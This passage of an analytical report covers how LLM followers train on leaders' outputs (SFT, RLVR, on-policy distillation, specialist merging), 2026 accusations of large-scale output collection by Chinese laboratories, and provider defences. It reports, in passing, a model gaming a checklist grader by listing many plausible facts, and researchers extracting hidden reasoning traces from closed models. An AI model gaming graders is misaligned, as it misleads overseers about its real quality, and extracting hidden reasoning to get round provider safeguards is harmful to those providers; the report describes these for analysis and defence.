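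However, a student can learn less from shorter traces. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two Qwen3-8B teachers that were almost equally accurate, at 58.98% and 58.92%. The second had been trained with a length penalty and wrote much shorter traces. Replacing the first teacher with the second lowered the student's accuracy from 58.96% to 56.88%. The researchers think the shorter traces skipped steps that the student needed. The experiment used the teacher's token probabilities, which closed models don't reveal, so it provides little direct evidence about training on a teacher's text alone. But if ordinary fine-tuning has the same problem, the summaries that companies show in place of raw traces would be poor training data even when they are accurate.

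Researchers have begun to measure how well a teacher's reasoning traces suit the student. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gives the student the first part of a correct solution and measures how often it can finish the rest, which shows whether it can use the teacher's intermediate steps. *Tailoring the Curriculum* (2026) argues that the choice of teacher matters only through the data it produces, and keeps reselecting the training examples to suit the student as it improves. In *TeacherGRPO*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026) train the teacher to write in a way the student can follow. They report large gains over other methods, but a follower can only do this if it has the teacher's weights.

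Nearly all of this evidence concerns students with at most 14 billion parameters. A follower trying to compete with a leader trains much larger models. The results for Dev3, where student and teacher were the same size, show no sign of a gap. Such a follower may therefore still benefit from learning from the strongest model it can access, despite the OpenThoughts results.

The students also inherited the limits of R1's training. R1 could not use tools such as search engines or calculators, and DeepSeek had applied little reinforcement learning to software engineering. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter R1 student on agent benchmarks, which require a model to complete tasks over many steps, and the student averaged 0.5. Models with 32 billion parameters that other groups had built for such tasks averaged between 11.3 and 34.7. Their larger size explains part of the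 gap, but the R1 student had also learned mostly from single-turn solutions to maths and coding problems, so it had hardly any examples of multi-step tasks to copy.

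## 2025–2026: Where teacher outputs enter current training

DeepSeek's student models of January 2025 received no further training after they were fine-tuned on the teacher's traces. By 2026, developers usually went on to train such a student at length on its own attempts. How much a follower gains from a leader's answers now depends on how much those answers improve the results of this later training.

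### The sequence, stage by stage

Olmo 3 is a recent model whose full training sequence is public, because the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, published the data and intermediate versions along with the final weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on about 5.5 trillion tokens, then mid-training on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen maths, code and question answering. The model then goes through a stage for long documents, followed by SFT, DPO and RLVR. Many developers have since added a last step that merges several specialist models into one.

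| Stage | What the model trains on | Possible use of a closed teacher's text |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Trillions of tokens, mostly from the web | Chatbot answers on web pages, sometimes added worked solutions |
| Mid-training | Selected text, heavy in maths and code | Worked solutions, instructions with answers |
| SFT | Prompts with answers | Reasoning traces and answers |
| Preference training | Pairs of answers | Judgements, or the answers themselves |
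| RLVR | The model's own attempts | None if a program does the checking |
| Merging specialists | The model's own text, scored by the specialists | None |

A closed teacher's text matters most in mid-training and SFT, where the student model learns to predict the next token. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says that SFT sets contain around a million prompts and that answers without the reasoning traces are very hard to train on.

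Ettinger and colleagues tested the effect of such material in mid-training by comparing two mixes with the same total number of tokens, one with reasoning traces and instruction data and one without. Including both raised the average score on tests of the base model from 48.8 to 50.7, and the maths score from 43.1 to 48.7. Because the experiment added both kinds of data at once, it can't separate the effect of the traces. Lambert, one of Olmo 3's developers, lists Olmo 3 as a project that uses OpenThoughts data, so at least some of its traces probably came from an open teacher.

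Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, including about nine days of post-training. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $2.75 million, not counting the research that went into the recipe. A later version with more reinforcement learning scored 80.6% on the 2024 AIME, while DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored 70.3% in the same evaluation.

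### Why RLVR needs some early successes

RLVR learns nothing from a question when all the attempts at it earn the same reward. For a model that succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that a group of eight contains both a success and a failure is

$$1-(1-p)^8-p^8$$

| Success rate per attempt | Groups that teach something | Attempts needed per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 10,000 |
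| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 104 |
| 5% | 34% | 24 |
| 20% | 83% | 10 |

Suppose a follower wants its model to fix bugs in large software projects, and the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts. With 1,000 tasks and eight attempts at each, only about eight tasks produce a signal for reinforcement learning, and the computing used on the other 992 is wasted. If fine-tuning on a few thousand of a teacher's solutions raises the success rate to 5%, the same 8,000 attempts yield a signal on about 337 tasks, 42 times as many. The student's imitations of the teacher may still be clumsy, but reinforcement learning can then improve them.

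The example assumes that all tasks are equally hard, but real task sets include some easy ones that a developer can begin with. Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, pointed out in June 2026 that a developer can also sample many attempts, fine-tune the model on the few correct ones and repeat. He considers this workable but somewhat wasteful of computing. R1-Zero had already shown that a strong base model can start without example traces.

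*OpenThoughts-Agent* includes a small test of the same idea on real agent tasks. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.7 on three benchmarks, and reinforcement learning alone raised that by only 0.9 points, to 3.6. When the researchers first fine-tuned it on traces from GLM-4.7, an open model, the average rose to 15.1, and reinforcement learning then raised it by another 6.6 points, to 21.7. A larger model might have had enough early successes to learn without the traces, but the researchers ran reinforcement learning only at this size.

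Finding out what a model could do with no teacher has also become harder. Olmo 3 includes a variant that goes straight from the base model to RLVR, but the base model's mid-training data already included reasoning traces. A recent Microsoft model learned to reason from scratch, according to its developers, but Millidge doubts that they removed every reasoning trace from its training text, because the internet is now full of them.

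### On-policy distillation

A student fine-tuned on a teacher's text learns what to do in situations the teacher gets into. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it has to continue from a point its training didn't cover, and it makes further mistakes. This problem gets worse as tasks get longer. RLVR avoids it by training on the student's own attempts, but gives only one reward per attempt. On-policy distillation also trains on the student's own attempts, and the teacher scores every token.

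The student writes an answer $y$. The teacher then reads it and computes its own probabilities $q$ at each position, and training minimises the reverse KL divergence between the student's probabilities $p$ and the teacher's:

$$L_{\text{rev}} = \sum_j \sum_k p(k \mid x, y_{<j}) \, \log \frac{p(k \mid x, y_{<j})}{q(k \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

The sum is zero when the two models agree everywhere. It is called "reverse" because it is weighted by the student's probabilities, whereas $L_{\text{token}}$ is weighted by the teacher's. A common shortcut uses only the token the student wrote, with $\log q(y_j) - \log p(y_j)$ as its reward. In the invented Canberra example, the student gave Melbourne a probability of 0.31 and the teacher gave it 0.02. The reward is therefore $\log(0.02/0.31) \approx -2.7$ if the student writes "Melbourne" and $\log(0.90/0.60) \approx +0.4$ if it writes "Canberra".

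Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) includes a real example in which a student model answers a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student did the arithmetic without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning, but not the final answer, which was predictable from those errors. RLVR would have marked the whole attempt wrong without locating the mistake.

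On-policy distillation can save a lot of computing. Thinking Machines, the company founded by Mira Murati, quotes results from Alibaba's Qwen3 report, in which a student that scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME after fine-tuning reached 67.6% with 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. With on-policy distillation instead, it reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours. In the company's own test, a student fine-tuned on 400,000 prompts scored 60%, then reached 70% after on-policy distillation on about 77,000 more. The company extrapolates that fine-tuning alone would have taken about two million prompts to reach 70%, and 9 to 30 times as much computing, depending on whether the computing used to generate the teacher's answers is counted. It calls this extrapolation optimistic.

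In a third experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model with reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy caught up with 50 to 100 times less computing. That figure excludes the computing used to train the teacher, so it applies only to copying a skill that another model already has. The company argues that reinforcement learning uses most of its computing to search for a good strategy, which a student can learn quickly once the teacher has found it.

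A follower would benefit greatly from doing this with a leader's best model, but an interface that returns only text doesn't supply the probabilities. Estimating them by repeated sampling is impractical. With 100 samples at every position, a 10,000-token trace would take a million requests, and the estimates would still miss the very unlikely tokens, which are the ones that reveal the student's mistakes.

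A cruder method works with text. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), a student starts a task on a computer, a teacher takes over partway through, and the student trains only on the teacher's actions. In one example, the student used a command whose output broke the task's requirements. The teacher identified the error from the output, corrected the command and verified the result. This gives the student examples of how to recover from the kinds of mistakes it makes. The teacher in the paper was an open model, GLM-4.6, but the method would also work with a closed model whose interface lets it continue from the student's work.

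### Merging specialists

Reinforcement learning in one domain tends to damage skills from another. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), most frontier laboratories that publish their methods now avoid this by training a separate specialist for each domain, such as maths, coding or agent tasks, and then using on-policy distillation to combine the specialists in one student. The specialist for each prompt's domain scores what the student writes. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models trained with this method, which its developers call multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD).

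In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared this method with the alternatives on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They fine-tuned one starting model, trained three specialists from it and tried several ways of combining the three skills in one model.

| Model | AIME 2026 (maths) | IFBench (instructions) | SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | Specialists' gains recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
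| Starting model | 54.5 | 42.7 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Specialist for each domain | 63.7 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning on all domains at once | 63.8 | 75.0 | 48.8 | 88% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' text | 63.4 | 81.0 | 45.8 | 82% |
| MOPD | 65.3 | 77.9 | 50.4 | 94% |

The last column averages over the three domains and includes two further tests. A follower with a closed teacher could take only the route in the fourth row. That route worked about as well as MOPD for maths and instructions, but in bug fixing, the domain with the longest tasks, it recovered only 65% of the gain, compared with 95% for MOPD.

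Ma and colleagues then replaced the maths specialist with Qwen3-235B, a larger and stronger model from the same family. The student's AIME 2026 score fell to 51.6%, below where it had started, and with another version of the loss it fell under 1%. Before training, the student's probabilities had differed about five times as much from the new teacher's as from the old one's. When the student writes something a teacher finds unlikely, most of the feedback is negative, so the student learns what to avoid but not what to do. Thinking Machines did get good results with a separately trained teacher, but its student had first learned from 400,000 traces by QwQ-32B, a model similar to the teacher, and so probably already wrote much like the teacher.

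Other groups have run into the same difficulty. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) reports that the method can struggle even when teacher and student come from the same base model, if they were fine-tuned differently. *Latent-MOPD* (2026) got teachers from other families to work by also aligning the student's internal representations with theirs, which requires the teacher's weights. A leader's closed model is therefore unsuitable, because it doesn't supply the probabilities and would probably be too different from the student even if it did. Its text can still help train the starting model or the specialists.

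MOPD is popular, but its advantage over plain fine-tuning is not settled. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which fine-tuning on teachers' text matched MOPD when well tuned, and averaging the specialists' weights recovered most of the gains. In *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026), basic MOPD did no better than distillation from the best single specialist until the researchers rescaled the feedback from each domain. If well-tuned fine-tuning generally matches MOPD, a follower with only teachers' text is at less of a disadvantage than Ma and colleagues' comparison implies, provided that the text includes the full reasoning.

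### Is distillation's share falling?

Lambert and Millidge both argue that people overrate what followers get from closed models. The technology analyst Ben Thompson had claimed that distillation now takes place during reinforcement learning and is becoming more important. Lambert replies that the leader's text belongs at the start of post-training. SFT supplied most of the improvement over the base model before developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and it now supplies a smaller part. A follower with a good SFT set still has to generate and filter more data and run long stages of reinforcement learning before it gets near models such as Kimi K3. Millidge likewise argues that distilled data gets a model started, but that the large gains come from RLVR, which would continue without access to any Western model.

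Lambert also doubts that the strongest closed models make the best teachers, and OpenThoughts-Agent supports him. The researchers fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter student separately on data from each of five teachers. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest teacher on the benchmarks but produced the worst student, which averaged 11.9. The student trained on data from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, averaged 18.6. The missing reasoning traces may partly explain the gap, but the experiment didn't test this.

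Inkling, which Thinking Machines released in July 2026, is the clearest documented case from a company. Thinking Machines pretrained the model itself, on 45 trillion tokens, and began post-training with supervised fine-tuning on data from open models, including Kimi K2.5. It says that this step used a small fraction of the compute and that most went to reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts. Reasoning scores kept rising throughout. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) placed the use of Kimi's data in the "final training phase", which could give the impression that it was the last step in training rather than the start of post-training. By the company's figures, Inkling scored well above Kimi K2.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work (63.8% against 51.3%), about the same on SWE-bench Verified, and lower on Humanity's Last Exam,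 a set of very hard questions, when both could use tools (46.0% against 50.2%).

Teacher outputs can still contribute a lot, however, when they account for only a small share of the computing. In the 8-billion-parameter experiment, reinforcement learning did little until a teacher had supplied a start, so the final score can't be meaningfully divided between the two. The venture-capital firm Sequoia makes a related argument in *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Even if distillation explains little of a Chinese model's total capability, it may explain much of its lead over American open models, because it shortens the expensive process of bringing a strong base model near the frontier. Sequoia is arguing for a legal way for American companies to train on American models, and it offers no measurement of that process. Lambert and Millidge also have a stake in the question, since Lambert works on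 open models and Millidge's company trains on models' outputs.

Lambert accepts that distillation is probably very useful when a follower enters a domain where it has no data pipeline yet. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. The follower would collect prompts, have a frontier model answer them and use the answers for a first round of SFT. OpenThoughts-Agent gives an idea of how large the gain could be, though for agent tasks rather than physics. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on 100,000 traces from GLM-4.7 raised its average on seven benchmarks from 22.8 to 44.8. Two models that other groups trained from Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning alone averaged about 27, but those groups used far fewer examples and had narrower aims, so the comparison overstates the advantage of training on traces.

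In most of these cases, the teacher was an open model. The evidence for the decline Lambert describes is therefore strongest for closed teachers in domains where good open teachers exist. Where only the leader's model can do the task, its solutions could still save a follower a long search.

### Paid experts, teacher models and the remaining work

Millidge argues that Chinese and Western laboratories are doing the same kind of thing. In his account, Western laboratories distill from people by spending billions of dollars on companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which pay specialists in maths, medicine or finance to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese laboratories get similar material from Western models and from each other's models. He suspects they use models because models are far cheaper and less trouble than people, as Zyphra also finds, and he thinks China has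 enough experts to replace the models if necessary.

The newsletter Interconnected, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026, suggests that they have less choice. He writes that China has no developed data-vendor industry, and one team told him that the vendors it tried delivered poor work. In his account, independent companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distill because they are short of good data. Laboratories inside large companies, such as Alibaba's Qwen team or Xiaomi's MiMo team, need distillation less because they can use data from the parent's other businesses. This rests on conversations rather than figures, but it would explain why the three companies that Anthropic accused in February 2026 were all independent. Both authors expect a cut-off to do only limited harm. According to Interconnected, the independents would suffer a real but temporary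 setback, because the data-labelling business is easy to enter.

Only a follower can replace experts with a stronger model in this way. A leader has to keep paying people for at least some solutions that no model can write yet.

Both kinds of solution still require tasks to train on. In OpenThoughts-Agent, the choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of teacher. With the same teacher throughout, 95 sources of tasks produced students with average scores from 2.0 to 18.8. The range across the five teachers was bound to be narrower because they were all strong models, but a second result also suggests that tasks matter more. Growing the training set from 31,600 to 100,000 examples by collecting more solutions to the same tasks barely changed scores. They rose again when a language model rewrote 997 questions about one piece of software into more than 21,000 variants. Selecting the tasks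 on which GPT-5 wrote the longest responses raised the average by about three points over a random selection, so a closed model can help even if nobody copies its answers.

Reinforcement learning needs environments as well as prompts. For bug fixing, a developer has to package a software project so that it runs in isolation, with a description of the bug and tests that fail until the model has fixed it. According to Millidge, the usual bottlenecks are the variety of these environments, their resistance to cheating and the reliability of their checks. Inkling's developers ran into cheating when they trained it to give factual answers. The model could fool a grader that used a checklist of what a good answer should contain by listing many plausible facts, some of which might match. The developers added a second grader that searches the web and penalises claims it can't confirm.

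A follower could use a leader's model for such grading, but Lambert thinks the strongest models are too expensive for this and that grading in reinforcement learning is too messy for a better grader to help much. Grading 30 million attempts, as many as Inkling's training used, would cost $3 million if the grader read 20,000 tokens per attempt at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens. That is slightly more than the entire 56-day run for Olmo 3 cost, but a large company could afford it.

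## 2026: Large-scale collection of outputs and the attempts to stop it

Most of the researchers in the experiments so far named their teacher model, which was often an open one. Companies that collect a closed model's answers against its owner's terms rarely name the model, and nearly everything known about large-scale collection of this kind comes from the models' owners and the US government. By the autumn of 2026, they had accused at least seven Chinese laboratories, giving counts of accounts and requests but little that outsiders could check.

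The dispute goes back to the release of DeepSeek's R1. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI said in early 2025 that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and that DeepSeek was among the companies under investigation. Just Security reports that OpenAI also told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. American followers have used distillation too. Engadget notes that, by OpenAI's account, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output.

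### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, gave the first detailed figures. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories had got access through resellers.

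MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, mostly about writing software and using tools. Moonshot's 3.4 million were on similar subjects, plus data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek's 150,000 included reasoning tasks and requests for uncontroversial answers to politically sensitive questions. They also included grading tasks that used Claude as a reward model, much as UltraFeedback had used GPT-4. Anthropic says collectors sometimes want new tasks for reinforcement learning rather than answers, which is consistent with the importance of tasks in OpenThoughts-Agent.

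Anthropic said it had identified each laboratory "with high confidence" from internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, matching observations by other companies. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It did not publish the underlying records.

Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic says the prompts were highly repetitive and concentrated on a few capabilities. A reseller's ordinary customers might also rush to a new model, but they would be less likely to send prompts like these.

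In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of collecting 28 million Claude responses, more than the three February campaigns combined (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). Anthropic has since attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories.

In September, Anthropic said that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests on to Claude over ten days, using 5,380 fraudulent accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Moonshot may have wanted training data, better answers for its customers, or both. The requests would be valuable for training because they come from real users. In 2021, OpenAI had to release a product to get prompts of this kind.

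### Checking the agencies' claims against release dates

The US government first made a general accusation on 23 April. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote to federal agencies that actors based mostly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

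On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development. Anthropic had made a weaker claim in February, that the companies' advances depended "in significant part" on American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic had quantified distillation's role in China's AI sector.

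The agencies published lists of the American models that each company had used, and readers can compare these with the models' release dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek used twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. At least eight of the twelve came out after DeepSeek had released both the original V3, in December 2024, and R1, in January 2025.

| Listed teacher | Released | Next DeepSeek release under the V3 or R1 name |
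|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The list is possible only if "V3" and "R1" include later versions, at least up to V3.2, but the agencies don't say that they do. They also date the collection to before Claude Sonnet 4.5 existed, so either the period or the list must be wrong. The MiniMax entry has a similar problem. It lists Gemini 3 Pro as a teacher, but Google released that model in November 2025, after MiniMax released M2 in October. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open model that anyone may download, and names one Google image model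 twice, the second time by its nickname, Nano Banana.

The companies may still have collected the data, but the lists are stronger evidence that they used American models than of which release benefited. Of the teachers on DeepSeek's list, only the older GPT models could have contributed to the original R1's performance in January 2025, because the others are too new.

The agencies also write that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* dates Moonshot's release of K3 to 16 July. That left 37 days to collect and filter the data, train on it and test the result. Lambert thinks the data is unlikely to have affected K3, given the timing.

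Fable 5's answers could still have had some effect on K3. All of Olmo 3's post-training took about nine days, although K3's surely took longer. Moonshot built K3 by merging specialists, so it could have trained or improved one late without repeating the rest. And if MiniMax could redirect its requests to a new model within a day, Moonshot could probably do the same. But the dates do rule out Fable 5's answers having shaped K3 from early in its development. The agencies' wording is compatible with that, since "significant" describes how much data Moonshot took, not what K3 gained from it.

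### OpenAI's statement and the reports about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models. The activity began at low volume on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI later found similar prompts from more than 15,000 users and said it had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July. It linked a core group to people associated with Moonshot but wasn't sure that all the operators belonged to the same group.

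Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI also didn't say how often the attempts succeeded, which models they targeted or how many of the users had ties to Moonshot.

Business Today suggested that Moonshot might have used the data to develop Kimi K3. That is unlikely, because the peak came eight days after K3's release. If the operators worked for Moonshot, they were more likely collecting data for a later model.

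That later model may have been Kimi K3.1 Pro. In late October the technology publication The Information reported, citing people with direct knowledge, that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* identifies these as K3.1 Pro and V4.1-Flash 1017, an upgrade DeepSeek launched on 17 October. The evidence is weaker than for Anthropic's accusations because the sources are anonymous and nobody has published account records or training data. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* adds that similar outputs from two models wouldn't prove the claim either.

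### Replies from China, and what Chinese documents show

Moonshot denied in July that it had created K3 by distillation. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said at the time that it was "too early" to judge whether K3 had been distilled from OpenAI's models. Moonshot, DeepSeek and OpenAI did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about Astra.

Chinese officials have responded in private. US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, according to a Reuters investigation that The Straits Times published in November as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting if the conduct amounted to intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap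 between the two countries' models is narrowing. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this.

For the same investigation, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These are the best public evidence of the practice because Chinese organisations wrote them. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. A third paper, from February 2026, describes using GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming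 problems, then training a smaller model on them.

These projects are tiny next to the alleged campaigns and were described openly, so they are not evidence of covert collection of millions of answers. They do show that training on American models' answers was normal in Chinese research, and Reuters concludes that it has become mainstream in industry too. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the practice makes economic sense because a team with little computing power can pay for one answer to a hard question and train on it repeatedly.

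Reuters found no government document telling companies to distill American models, though Beijing does encourage distillation in general. In January 2026 eight agencies published a manufacturing policy package that supports it as a way to build small, cheap models for factories. Chinese developers have recently asked the industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins, according to one person familiar with the discussions.

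### From exchanges to training data

Anthropic did not publish the length of the exchanges, which determines how much a follower can learn from millions of them. Lambert estimated the total number of tokens in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written for his newsletter Interconnects in response to the February accusations. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. For comparison, the SFT set for Olmo 3 contained 20 billion tokens, and he considered a set ten times that size very reasonable.

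The table below applies his assumption to each campaign.

| Campaign | Exchanges or requests | Tokens (billions) | Multiple of Olmo 3's SFT set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February accusation | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 | 0.08–0.19 |
| Moonshot, February accusation | 3.4 million | 34–85 | 1.7–4.3 |
| MiniMax, February accusation | 13 million | 130–325 | 6.5–16 |
| Alibaba-linked operators, June | 28 million | 280–700 | 14–35 |
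| Peak of the campaign against OpenAI, July | 16,000 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.01–0.02 |

The true amounts could be much smaller. In software tasks, most of the text in an exchange is often code that the model reads, and a follower gains little from collecting its own input. Answers to grading tasks may be only a few words long. The agencies' phrase "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" would also fit an average of about 1,000 tokens per exchange. At that average, the three February campaigns together would have produced slightly fewer tokens than one Olmo 3 SFT set contains. The amounts could also be larger, because Anthropic could count only the accounts it had found.

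The data would have cost far less than the billions of dollars Millidge says Western laboratories spend on human experts. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, 150 to 400 billion tokens would have cost between $2.3 million and $6 million, and the agencies say the companies paid less by sharing premium subscriptions.

Lambert thinks the Moonshot and MiniMax data could have meaningfully improved a model's post-training, though he adds that adapting another model's answers to one's own training is a research problem. He dismisses DeepSeek's share as negligible for V4, the model it was then developing. That is reasonable for a developer with its own strong reasoning models, but it wouldn't hold for a weaker follower. DeepSeek's own student models reached their 2025 maths scores after training on 4.3 billion tokens, not far above the upper estimate for DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude.

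### Defences

A leader can withhold the most useful text, refuse service to suspected collectors, or make the text less useful for training.

OpenAI took the first approach with o1 in 2024, when it replaced the reasoning trace with a summary. Lambert thinks fear of distillation is probably also why Google stopped showing Gemini's traces, which s1 had used. In July 2026, independent researchers recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models and reported the weaknesses they had exploited, after which their attacks stopped working. Anthropic has since limited which accounts and models can reuse a protected trace. It also runs two classifiers to detect attempts to make Claude reveal its reasoning.

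Even when a developer hides a model's reasoning traces, customers still see its summaries or final answers and the commands it issues when it works with tools. In tasks with many steps, those commands may be a large part of what a follower wants to copy.

To find suspected collectors, leaders look for patterns across accounts, because a single request usually looks harmless. Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign's start, and has tightened identity checks. It shares what it learns with other laboratories and cloud providers. Without such sharing, each company would see only a fraction of the requests from a collector that uses several companies.

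#### Altered responses

The third, more contentious approach, which the US agencies recommend, is for companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected collectors. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the options include giving less detailed reasoning, varying the style, and sending requests to a weaker model without telling the customer. This is attractive because the collector may train on inferior data for weeks before noticing.

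Student models tolerate some bad data. In the OpenThoughts experiments, removing wrong answers from the training set brought no significant improvement, so a provider might have to degrade its answers considerably to do much harm. Collectors also check for degraded answers, according to the agencies. The larger objection is that a provider may mistake a legitimate customer for a collector. A customer who gets an error message can complain, but one who unknowingly gets worse answers may rely on them.

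#### Antidistillation sampling

Savani, Trockman and colleagues proposed a more precise version in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). A language model usually has several acceptable ways to continue a sentence, and some of them teach a student less than others. The method shifts the teacher's choices towards those. If the teacher gives token $k$ the probability $q_k$, it instead samples from

$$q'_k = \frac{q_k \, e^{\lambda h_k}}{\sum_i q_i \, e^{\lambda h_i}}$$

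Here $h_k$ estimates how much training on token $k$ would harm a student, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect. To estimate $h_k$, the provider takes a small stand-in for the student, slightly changes its parameters so that the stand-in does worse on a benchmark, and checks which tokens become more probable. Training a student on those tokens should move its parameters in the same harmful direction.

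Suppose the teacher writes "so" next with probability 0.60, "then" with probability 0.39 and a wrong number with probability 0.01, and that $\lambda h$ is 0 for "so" and 1 for the other two. The new probabilities are about 0.36, 0.63 and 0.016. The teacher now usually writes "then", which is equally correct, and the wrong number remains rare because its probability started at only 0.01.

In tests with small models on maths problems, students that learned from the altered traces did much worse than students that learned from ordinary traces, even when the teacher was about equally accurate in both cases. But the teacher's accuracy falls as $\lambda$ rises, because a reasoning trace involves thousands of such choices and slightly more frequent errors add up. All customers would get less accurate outputs unless the provider altered only suspicious traffic. Running the stand-in alongside the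 teacher also takes extra computing, and it is uncertain how well a small stand-in predicts harm to a much larger student with different pretraining. If a provider already hides its traces, the method could alter only answers and summaries, which are shorter and leave less room for changes.

### How far collection has fallen

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* that early evidence suggested its new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by about 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the underlying measure, the number of reasoning tokens extracted, as "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

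KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that Anthropic made these measurements itself, on its own platform, and that they don't show whether the collectors gave up or went elsewhere. The count could also omit any collection that the classifiers miss.

The number of tokens a follower still gets also matters more than the percentage it loses. If a follower had been getting 100 billion reasoning tokens, a fall of 90 to 99% would leave it with 1 to 10 billion. DeepSeek's student models needed 4.3 billion. If leaders' text mainly serves to prepare a student model for reinforcement learning, the remaining tokens might be enough, provided they covered the right tasks.

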